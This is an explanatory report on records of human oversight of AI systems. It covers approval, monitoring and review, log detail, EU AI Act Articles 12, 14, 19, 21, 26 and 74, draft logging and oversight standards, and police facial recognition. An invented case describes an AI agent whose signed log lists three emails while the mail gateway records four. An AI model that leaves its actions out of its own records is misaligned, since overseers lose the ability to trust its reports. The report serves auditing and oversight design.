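# Human oversight of deployed AI systems: what is logged, in what detail, and what regulators ask to see

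## What a record of human oversight is

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people who monitor the system while it is in use and can correct, overrule or stop it. Organisations rely on it where a system's mistake could mean that someone loses a job, goes undiagnosed or is detained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a minimal definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that requires at least one person to monitor the system's operation, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate work that someone must assign to particular people, and treats it as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

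A record of oversight is whatever an organisation can later produce to show that human oversight took place. Authorities, customers and insurers increasingly want to see one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will require logging and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, but only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Most requests so far have therefore been made under other rules.

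### Forms of oversight

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, watch a system that runs by itself and step in when necessary, or review afterwards what the system did. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approving from watching by what happens if the person does nothing. A manager who must sign every rejection letter is a "gate", because no letter goes out without the signature. A manager who has an hour to stop letters before they go out automatically is a "switch". Engineers usually call the gate a human "in the loop" and the switch a human "on the loop".

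If a person must approve each output, the log records every approval, but if the person monitors the system and can step in, it records only the interventions. A week without interventions may mean that the overseer followed every output and found nothing wrong, or that the overseer was out of the room. Baum and Laux point out that attentive watching without intervention has no causal effect on the output, although much of good oversight consists of it. An organisation that relies on watching therefore needs some other record of it, such as a duty roster or acknowledged alerts.

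Review afterwards comes too late to change the decision under review, but the reviewer can change what the system does next, for instance by adjusting its settings or having the provider retrain it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. A delay alone does not make oversight a review afterwards. If an employer holds back a day's decisions until someone has checked the batch, the checker can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux count this as real-time oversight with a delay. They also recognise a form that starts earlier, in which people set limits on what a system may do and revise them as they see how it behaves. The natural record of that work is a dated history of the limits and who changed them.

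*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a weakness in each form of oversight. People who approve individual decisions start to rubber-stamp them as volume rises, people who watch the system become less vigilant over time, and people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining these forms according to what is at stake, with case-by-case approval reserved for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

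Rubber-stamping is the weakness that causes the most trouble for anyone reading a log. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can affect experts as well as novices and can reduce a compulsory approval to a formality. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Baum and Laux go further and argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a component of the process and does not oversee it at all.

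### Ability to log, log, and evidence of judgement

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. The system's ability to keep a log, the log itself, and evidence that a person exercised judgement are three different things, though people often treat them as one. A vendor's brochure may show that a system can keep a log, but it cannot show that the customer switched logging on or that anyone thought about the entries.

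*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how records of human approval differ in what they support. A firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to summarise and email documents, and claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved the emails sent in March. The evidence for one March email is good because the agent's log, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway all record the same recipient and attachment, and the server holds a user's prior approval. For another, the agent's chat window registered a click on "confirm", but the server holds no permission that covers the email. This second record supports only the claim that the interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account.

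An agent's own record of its approvals is weak evidence of them, so Zhao wants a second record from a component that the agent does not control. This is needed even if the agent's log is digitally signed, because signatures can reveal that someone altered an entry but not that an event was never recorded. In the same invented case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway's record shows four.

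Even a complete and accurate log may lack the facts needed to establish human oversight. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A list of actions with their times and permissions shows neither. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, states that a record of a human decision should include the approver's identity and authority, the information on the screen, the decision, its time and any changes the person made. Many logs have no review record, which is the part of a log that shows what a person saw, decided and changed.

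A system can fill in most of those fields automatically, but not the reasons. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, which captures events automatically, from active record-keeping, which needs a person to write something down. A written reason is better evidence of judgement than a click, particularly if it mentions a fact about the case that was missing from the machine's output. It isn't proof, because a busy reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file.

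Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish between records *from* a system, which describe what it did, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments and training manuals, which often describe what should happen. Organisations asked about oversight tend to have plenty of the second kind. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that the overseer was trained and that a stop button exists, but not whether the overseer ever catches a mistake. Finding that out requires a test in which someone counts the errors overseers detect while supervising the system for a time. Such tests are expensive, and their results may not apply to another workplace.

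### Three levels of detail

Logs also differ in how finely they divide events. A per-action record has one entry for each decision, output or tool call (an instruction an AI system uses to operate another program), including any human approval. A per-session record has one entry for each whole period of use, such as a shift, a conversation or an operation. An aggregate record holds totals or rates over many uses, such as a monthly error rate.

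The entries in a log file matter more than the file itself. *Agentic process evidence*, by Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog, proposes a format for coding agents in which each run produces one log file. The file must contain a timeline of events and can record individual tool calls. A signed statement then links the sessions to the finished code. The statement must name an accountable owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional, so it can be formally complete without showing that anybody looked at the code.

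An invented example shows what each level is useful for. An employer uses a hiring tool that ranks 1,000 applications in a day. The tool works roughly like the systems that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It extracts the relevant facts from each CV and from the job description, converts them into numbers, scores how well they match and sorts the applicants by score. Five recruiters then review the rankings in 40 sessions, eight per recruiter, with 25 applications in each session. They can confirm a ranking or override it. An override is a human decision that departs from what the system recommended or was about to do. Of the 1,000 rankings, 50 are wrong, meaning that a careful expert with the same documents would have placed the applicant somewhere clearly different.

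The per-action record for application 417 might read: position 640, model version 3.2, opened by recruiter C at 10:14:05, confirmed without change at 10:14:47. This shows who approved the ranking, when, and what the tool had proposed, but not whether C read the CV during those 42 seconds or whether 640 was the right position. If application 417 is one of the 50 wrong rankings, its entry looks the same as those of the 950 sound ones, because the tool cannot detect its own mistake. If the log keeps only the final position, nobody can tell later whether the tool misread the CV or read it correctly and scored it badly.

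The per-session record has one line for the same stretch of work: recruiter C, 10:05 to 10:55, 25 applications, two overrides. It gives the length of the session directly, and an average of two minutes per application. The average can mislead, because C may have spent 20 minutes on each of two difficult candidates and 26 seconds on each of the other 23. Unless the line lists the applications, it does not show that application 417 was among them.

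The aggregate record covers the whole day. Its override rate, overrides divided by outputs reviewed, does not show whether the recruiters caught the tool's errors, even when it equals the tool's error rate. Suppose the recruiters made 50 overrides, so that both rates are 5 per cent. Let *k* be the number of wrong rankings among the 50 they changed, and assume that changing a wrong ranking corrects it and changing a sound one makes it wrong. The recruiters missed 50 − *k* errors and introduced another 50 − *k*, leaving 100 − 2*k* wrong rankings. The same 5 per cent override rate could therefore leave no errors if *k* is 50, 50 errors if *k* is 25, as many as without any review, or 100 errors if *k* is zero.

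To find the error rate, someone has to reassess a share of the applications without relying on the tool. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests analysing a defined sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. In the hiring example that means 100 applications a day, about five of which will have been decided wrongly. Chance will move that count between one and nine on most days, so a single day's sample cannot reveal a rise from 5 to 6 per cent. Over twenty working days the sample grows to 2,000 applications, and chance moves the measured rate only between about 4 and 6 per cent, so a rise to 8 per cent would stand out.

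| Question | Per-action record | Per-session record | Aggregate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved application 417? | Yes | Only if the entry lists the applications | No |
| Did the recruiter change its ranking? | Yes | Usually only the number of changes | No |
| How long did the session last? | Only if entries carry times and a session number | Yes | At most an average |
| Is the error rate rising? | Only after someone re-examines a sample | No | Yes, if it rests on re-examined samples over time |
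| Did the recruiter think about application 417? | Clues at best | No | No |

An organisation can calculate session totals and monthly rates from per-action entries, but it cannot recover the entries from the totals. This is a reason to keep the most detailed record. However, storage costs money, and a detailed log of reviews also contains detailed information about the reviewers and applicants.

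Some problems only become visible across many cases. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews. It transcribes them less accurately when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager sees transcription warnings for single applicants and can set a score aside. A technician monitors whether scores diverge between groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. The technician, who has aggregate figures, may see that a low score the manager finds unremarkable belongs to a pattern.

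### Who holds which record

The AI Act's terms are useful even for cases the Act does not yet cover. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the example, the provider is the software company that sells the hiring tool and the deployer is the employer.

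*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides logging for AI agents in the same way, with developers building the capacity to log and deployers configuring it for their own setting and monitoring the results. The provider therefore normally holds the design documents, test results and instructions for use. It also gathers aggregate data on how its product performs in use, which the AI Act calls post-market monitoring. The deployer normally holds the per-action and per-session records, along with the staff rosters and training files that put a recruiter's click in context. But if the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may store the logs, and the deployer may see only what the contract and the software allow. If the provider has built its tool on another company's language model, that company holds some of the technical information, and Punzi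 and colleagues warn that the resulting gaps can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system at all.

Outside reviewers start with much less information. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state designates to carry out conformity assessments, which check that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Where the law requires a notified body, it examines the provider and the provider's documents. The employer has not used the tool at that point, so there is no entry for application 417 to inspect, and notified bodies seldom see deployers' logs later. A market surveillance authority is the public authority that checks products already in use. It can demand documents and logs, but it has none until it asks, and what it receives depends on what the provider built the system to record and what the deployer kept.

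A private auditor works for whoever hires it, which may be the provider, the deployer or a customer, and sees the records that the contract gives it access to. Zhao advises buyers to ask a vendor, before they sign, whether they or an auditor they choose can obtain the records behind its claims. Zhao also advises auditors to agree with the operator beforehand on what would confirm or refute a claim. If a record is missing, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

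## The EU AI Act and its draft standards

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging and the means of human oversight, and requires deployers to appoint overseers and keep the logs. For almost every kind of system, it does not specify what a log must contain or how finely it must break down events. Three technical standards should settle some of this, but as of October 2026 none had legal effect under the Act.

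A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, among them hiring, education, credit and policing. It covers the hiring tool that ranked 1,000 applications. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

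### New dates and exceptions

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated edition of the logging provision. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, attribute the postponement to late standards and member states' delay in setting up authorities and conformity assessment, which together had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

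Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In 2029, a private employer could therefore still be using a hiring tool from 2026 without any log that meets the Act's requirements.

The authorities' powers took effect before the duties did. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, but only for rules that already apply. Any logs an authority obtains from a hiring tool today exist because of another law, a contract or the employer's own choice.

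The amendment also changed which products the logging rules will cover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes a new power for the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for some products under Annex I. These articles cover logging, human oversight, the provider's duty to keep logs and the authorities' access to them. The Commission may use the power only where the product law already protects people at least as well, and it must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Until then, a lift manufacturer cannot be sure how much of Article 12 will apply to it. The Act's logging and oversight articles do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which are in a separate part of Annex I.

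A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes more systems. According to the amending regulation's recitals, software that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience does not perform a safety function, even inside a regulated product.

### Logging under Article 12

A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, gives three purposes that this logging has to serve:

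- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which a change may amount to a "substantial modification";
- supporting the provider's post-market monitoring;
- enabling the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In the hiring example, a new model version would be relevant to the first purpose, and a count of CVs that the tool failed to read to the second. The 42 seconds Recruiter C spent on application 417 might be relevant to the third, since an employer monitoring the tool has reason to check how staff use it. But the article concerns the operation of the system and does not mention the attention of the people supervising it.

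Article 12 covers the ability to log but does not itself require the deployer to switch logging on. That duty can arise indirectly, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer that disables logging against the instructions breaks the Act. If the instructions present detailed logging as optional, it is much less clear whether an employer that leaves it off does so too.

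The Act sets no general list of fields, format or level of detail for logs. It requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so it has some influence over the standard it must meet. A company that sells its hiring tool as a sorting aid might log one entry per ranking run, with the model version and the number of CVs. A competitor might log every application, every page a recruiter opened and every change of position. Both could argue that they comply, but only the competitor's customers could find out who confirmed a particular application. Remote biometric identification is the exception, because Article 12(3) prescribes minimum log contents for it, including the identity of the people who verified a match under Article 14(5).

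The open wording is defensible because a lift controller that reads sensors many times a second and a tool that ranks CVs have few events in common, and a list covering both would suit neither. But it mainly disadvantages deployers, which cannot recover events that the provider never designed the tool to capture. Authorities will also have trouble comparing two products whose logs divide the same work into different events.

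### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

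All of these are abilities, and a provider can demonstrate most of them with a manual, training materials and a test of the interface. Article 14 does not require the system to record whether an overseer ever used them. An interface that warns recruiters about automation bias may satisfy the article even if the recruiters keep confirming every ranking. Langer and colleagues found the same gap in compliance checklists.

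Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists the deployer's other oversight tasks: following the instructions for use, implementing the oversight measures, ensuring that input data suit the system's purpose, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so the employer in the example can decide whether five recruiters are enough for 1,000 applications, but using only one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to provide support.

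These duties generate documents such as appointment letters, training certificates and duty rosters. An appointment letter can show that recruiter C had the authority to change a ranking, a fact that Janssen found missing from ordinary lists of actions. It does not show whether C had time to use that authority on a particular morning. The Act requires an ordinary deployer to keep a review record only if the system generates one automatically or the provider's instructions call for one.

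The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Article 4 previously required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and it now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The stricter wording of Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems. Training records for everyone else who works with a system may become less detailed, which could make it harder for an employer to show later that a recruiter's manager understood the tool.

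### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so who must keep the hiring tool's log depends on the contract and on whose servers the tool runs. A log held by a third company, such as the supplier of the underlying language model, may fall outside both duties. Article 25 requires the provider and that supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but it does not specifically mention logs.

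The logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Six months is short for many disputes. An applicant whom the tool ranked 640th on 10 January might learn in August that other applicants of the same age had also done badly. By then, the employer could have deleted the log entry. The employer would have to argue that six months was appropriate for a hiring tool, and there is no case law yet on that question.

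By contrast, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, records *about* the system can therefore be kept 20 times as long as records *from* it. Someone investigating an old decision may find a full description of how oversight was supposed to work, but no record of what happened in that case.

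The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, but it has to send ordinary monitoring data to the provider only "where relevant". If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

Article 72 requires providers to have a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its life. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider uses them to check that the product still meets the Act's requirements. A monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. These rules do not oblige an employer to send its whole log to the provider. In practice, the provider is likely to receive complaints, fault reports and aggregate figures, perhaps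 including an override rate.

### Notified bodies and self-assessment

Under Article 43, no notified body takes part in the conformity assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, declares that the product conforms and affixes the CE marking. The Act's recitals justify this on the grounds that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different, and they present self-assessment as suitable at least for an initial phase. Hiring is one of the seven areas, so no notified body will examine the design of the ranking tool or the entry for application 417.

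In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal) or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. For Annex I products subject to the full high-risk rules, the assessment required by the product law also covers the AI requirements, which is why notified bodies question makers of medical devices.

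Annex VII sets out what a notified body can and must do when the Act's own procedure applies. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the product's technical documentation. It has full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

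The body later carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still applies the approved quality management system. A provider that promised to analyse customers' complaints every month, for example, may have to show that it does. The provider must give the body access to the premises where its AI systems are designed, developed and tested, and must share all necessary information. The body can also retest a certified system.

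Such an audit could include some of a deployer's records, because a provider that hosts its product holds customers' logs and may have extracts from them in its monitoring files. But Annex VII gives the notified body no right to enter the deployer's premises or demand the deployer's own log, so an auditor who wants to know how the recruiters behave will usually see only what reached the provider.

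A body cannot do any of this under the AI Act until a member state has designated it. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, explains that an authority must first verify the body and then officially inform the Commission and the other member states. The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but it is uncertain whether any body had completed the procedure by early December 2026. According to the amending regulation, national frameworks were late, which suggests slow progress. The Commission has announced guidelines on designation as part of a wider series on the Act. It is also uncertain whether final guidance on the high-risk duties has appeared.

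### Authorities' access to logs

Article 21 gives public authorities a more direct route. A competent authority can send the provider a reasoned request for everything necessary to demonstrate that a system conforms. It can also demand the automatically generated logs, again to the extent that the provider controls them. In the amended Act, "competent authority" covers both market surveillance authorities and the authorities that designate notified bodies. The EDPS, which wrote the checklist on human intervention, takes this role for systems that EU institutions use, so it will also be able to ask for their logs.

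Article 21 applies only to providers. If the employer in the example runs the tool on its own servers, the authority cannot get recruiter C's entries by asking the software company under that article. It must then use Article 74, which applies the general EU regulation on market surveillance to every kind of operator under the AI Act, including deployers. That regulation lets the authority demand documents and data relevant to compliance and inspect premises without notice. Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities. Part of the difference is convenience, because Article 21 expressly names the logs, while an authority dealing with a deployer has to rely on broader wording.

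Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where their task requires it. They can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess conformity and tests and checks based on the provider's documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Questions about human oversight seldom depend on source code. It could show that the interface let a recruiter confirm a ranking without opening the CV, but the authority would need the per-action record to show that recruiter C did so.

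| Who asks | Who must answer | What they can obtain | Does this reach the deployer's logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body before certification | Provider | Technical documentation, development data, further tests and, as a last resort, the trained model | No |
| Notified body in a later audit | Provider | Access to development premises, necessary information, further tests | Only if the provider holds them |
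| Competent authority under Article 21 | Provider | Evidence of conformity and automatically generated logs | Only if the provider controls them |
| Market surveillance authority under Article 74 | Any operator, including the deployer | Relevant documents and data; from providers also development data and, under conditions, source code | Yes, if the deployer kept them |
| Person affected by a decision under Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

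An authority will usually need a reason to look at the logs, such as a complaint or a reported incident. By then the six-month retention period may have ended. A deployer therefore has grounds to suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a dispute, even though the logging articles do not expressly require this.

### How far the standards have got

Since the Act does not prescribe what a log must contain, providers will look to standards for this. Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A list of events in a harmonised logging standard could therefore become what many industries normally log.

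The standards meant to support the Act are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard concerns how a provider runs its organisation. The standards on logging and oversight were still in development then.

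To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if national members supported them at the enquiry stage, when members and stakeholders comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the drafters will then deal with the comments in the next version. The two organisations call this measure exceptional and temporary. It brings standards into use sooner, but an objection that a draft on logging neglects human reviewers might not affect the first edition. The drafting process has also drawn criticism, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for the Commission to make it more open.

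Two of the drafts deal with logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. If that holds, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt before their duties begin. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* also lists it as a final draft.

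According to Smith, ISO and its sister body IEC supply the technical specification, and the European standard connects it to the Act. The European draft cites the ISO/IEC text in a way that makes some or all of that text a requirement, so a provider will need both documents.

### Events and traceability in prEN 18229-1

The European draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. It defines an event broadly, as a change of state or of a set of circumstances, and a note includes expected changes that do not occur. This could be useful for oversight by watching. If a designer treated an alert left unacknowledged for ten minutes as an event, the log would contain some evidence of the overseer's absence.

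The examples in the draft are more technical. They cover changes in sensor readings and other inputs, in performance and accuracy, in security status, and in the storage and quality of data. None of them is a human decision. The list is not exhaustive, but a provider that works through it item by item could produce a thorough log with no record of human review.

The definition of traceability for Article 12 has the same emphasis. It means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the hiring example, a log could meet this definition by recording that model version 3.2 ranked 1,000 applications for an ordinary office job, even if it did not record whether anyone read them.

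The draft has the provider determine the appropriate level of traceability and evaluate the hazardous situations it has identified. A table then adds requirements for situations with particular characteristics. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. This could extend retention well beyond six months, such as when a system misses a disease that takes years to produce symptoms. Retention therefore also depends on which hazards the provider has identified. If the provider has not considered that its tool might unfairly exclude a group of applicants, the table adds no requirements for that harm.

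CEN offers the opening clauses as a free sample and sells the complete draft. The sample's contents page lists later clauses on continual reassessment of which events to log, storage, and protection of the log and privacy. Other clauses group events by the purposes in Article 12. One covers events that help the deployer monitor the system, but its heading alone does not show whether these events include approvals and overrides.

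### Triggers, contents and storage in ISO/IEC 24970

The international draft comes closer to a record of human decisions. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version that members voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, lists the possible components of a log entry: a time, a source, an event type, the data themselves and a severity level. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type. Recruiter C's decision to move an applicant from position 640 to position 90 would fit this format easily. Confirming position 640 without change would also fit, but the draft does not give it as an example. A log built only around overrides would miss these unchanged confirmations, where automation bias goes unnoticed.

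The draft uses "controller" for whoever or whatever intervenes, and defines it as an authorised human or another external agent. An entry showing that a controller stopped a process may therefore not be evidence that a person did. Anyone who relies on such an entry for human oversight needs to check the source field and know which accounts belong to people.

The provider has to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant and which of the relevant ones to log. The logging frequency can vary, with more entries during a cyberattack, for example. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging has costs and can slow the system down.

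In the technical documentation, the provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and for logging them. The documentation must also specify any interaction with human controllers. Notified bodies and authorities can read it even when they have no log. If a hiring tool records overrides but not confirmations, an examiner could ask why before any employer has used the tool, early enough for the provider to change what it records.

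The free sample gives only headings for triggers, contents and storage. The headings divide triggers into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Subheadings under normal operation include software errors, user requests and the outcomes of those requests. Those under automated monitoring include unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs. Human oversight has no subheadings.

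VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the same version, though VDE also sells consulting on the subject. The log contents it describes mostly concern errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. Entries also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The privacy condition could exclude the approver's name, which the *Agent Operating System* proposal treats as an essential part of a record of human decision. A provider could use a staff number or pseudonym instead, as long as someone keeps the key linking it to the person.

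According to VDE, only logs that a law or regulation requires need long-term storage, with secure backups. The organisation sets the rules on who can read, write or delete entries. A third party may have access only if it holds the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. The draft imposes no fixed schema, but its annex offers a sample data structure for providers to adapt.

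### Human oversight in prEN 18229-3

VDE described an earlier plan to put logging, transparency and human oversight in a single standard. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. The draft costs at least 105.20 euros. DIN's free contents page lists the draft's subjects but not its requirements.

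Its headings sort oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by these names, people either check the system afterwards, step in when alerted, or watch it all the time. The first would naturally leave a record of the reviewer's findings, the second an alert with a response time, and the third a duty roster with periodic checks.

The text has no separate category for approval of every output before it takes effect. A similar measure appears in the separate clause on remote biometric identification, under a heading about preventing unreviewed outputs by technical means. The text may accommodate approval elsewhere. If it does not, the provider of a hiring tool that relies on recruiters to confirm each ranking would have to work out which category its main safeguard belongs to.

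Other headings cover practical causes of failure, including the time available to react, overload and conflict among overseers' tasks, and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. A section on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer includes limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other precautions. This suggests that the drafters want to restrict how much danger a provider can leave to its customers' staff, though the heading does not give the limit. The intervention functions closely follow Article 14, with separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on bringing the system to a safe state.

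The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, as distinct from making people aware of it. Such a test could provide the measurement that Article 14 leaves out, and a notified body or authority could read the results if they went into the technical documentation. But according to the contents page, the clause shares a single page with the start of the next subject, which leaves little room for details such as the number of participants, the share of deliberate errors to include or the passing score.

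## Facial recognition by police

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It is the only use for which the AI Act lists what a log must contain. Police mostly use facial recognition, either live or retrospective. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Retrospective systems compare a picture from an investigation, such as a still from a shop's camera, with stored pictures of known people.

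In both cases, software converts each face into numbers and calculates how similar two faces are. A live system sends an alert when the similarity exceeds a threshold, and an officer then decides whether the passer-by is the person on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past unnoticed.

### The four items in Article 12(3)

From 2 December 2027, these systems must at least be able to log four things under Article 12(3):

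- the date and time at which each use starts and ends;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input data;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5).

For a live system, the first two items form a per-session record, for example that a camera van operated from 10:05 to 15:20 with a particular watchlist. The article does not specify whether the log must preserve the watchlist or only identify it. The other two items apply to individual matches and link the picture of a face to the people who checked it, so they come close to a per-action record. The log does not have to include faces that match nobody.

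The list includes who verified a result, but not what each person decided, how long they took or what was on their screen. A log with two staff numbers beside each matched face could satisfy the wording even if it omitted one person's doubts about the match. The general duty of traceability may require more detail than the list does.

### Verification by two people

Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recitals, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically. The log would then be the main evidence that the second check took place.

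The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The police, the most obvious users, may therefore need only one reviewer in some countries. The exception could also weaken the log, because its fourth item refers to the people who verify results under Article 14(5). It is unclear whom an exempt police force would have to name.

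The word "separately" matters as much as the number of people. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two reviewers err independently, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten, although the log contains two confirmations for each match. Real pairs probably fall in between, since both people look at the same blurred picture.

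The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on biometric identification. DIN's contents list shows that its headings cover blocking unreviewed results, the review process and its interface, mechanisms for reviewers' independence, documentation, and reviewers' competence. Blocking unreviewed results would make the check a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and an independence mechanism might hide the first answer from the second reviewer. The headings don't show whether the draft requires either design. The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, also has a clause on biometric identification, with a heading for each of the four items in Article 12(3).

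### What British forces publish

The AI Act does not apply to British police, so their records cannot show how well anyone complies with Article 12(3). Many British deployments would also be illegal in the EU, where the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The records that British forces already publish can still be compared with the minimum that Article 12(3) requires, though the forces' internal logs may contain more.

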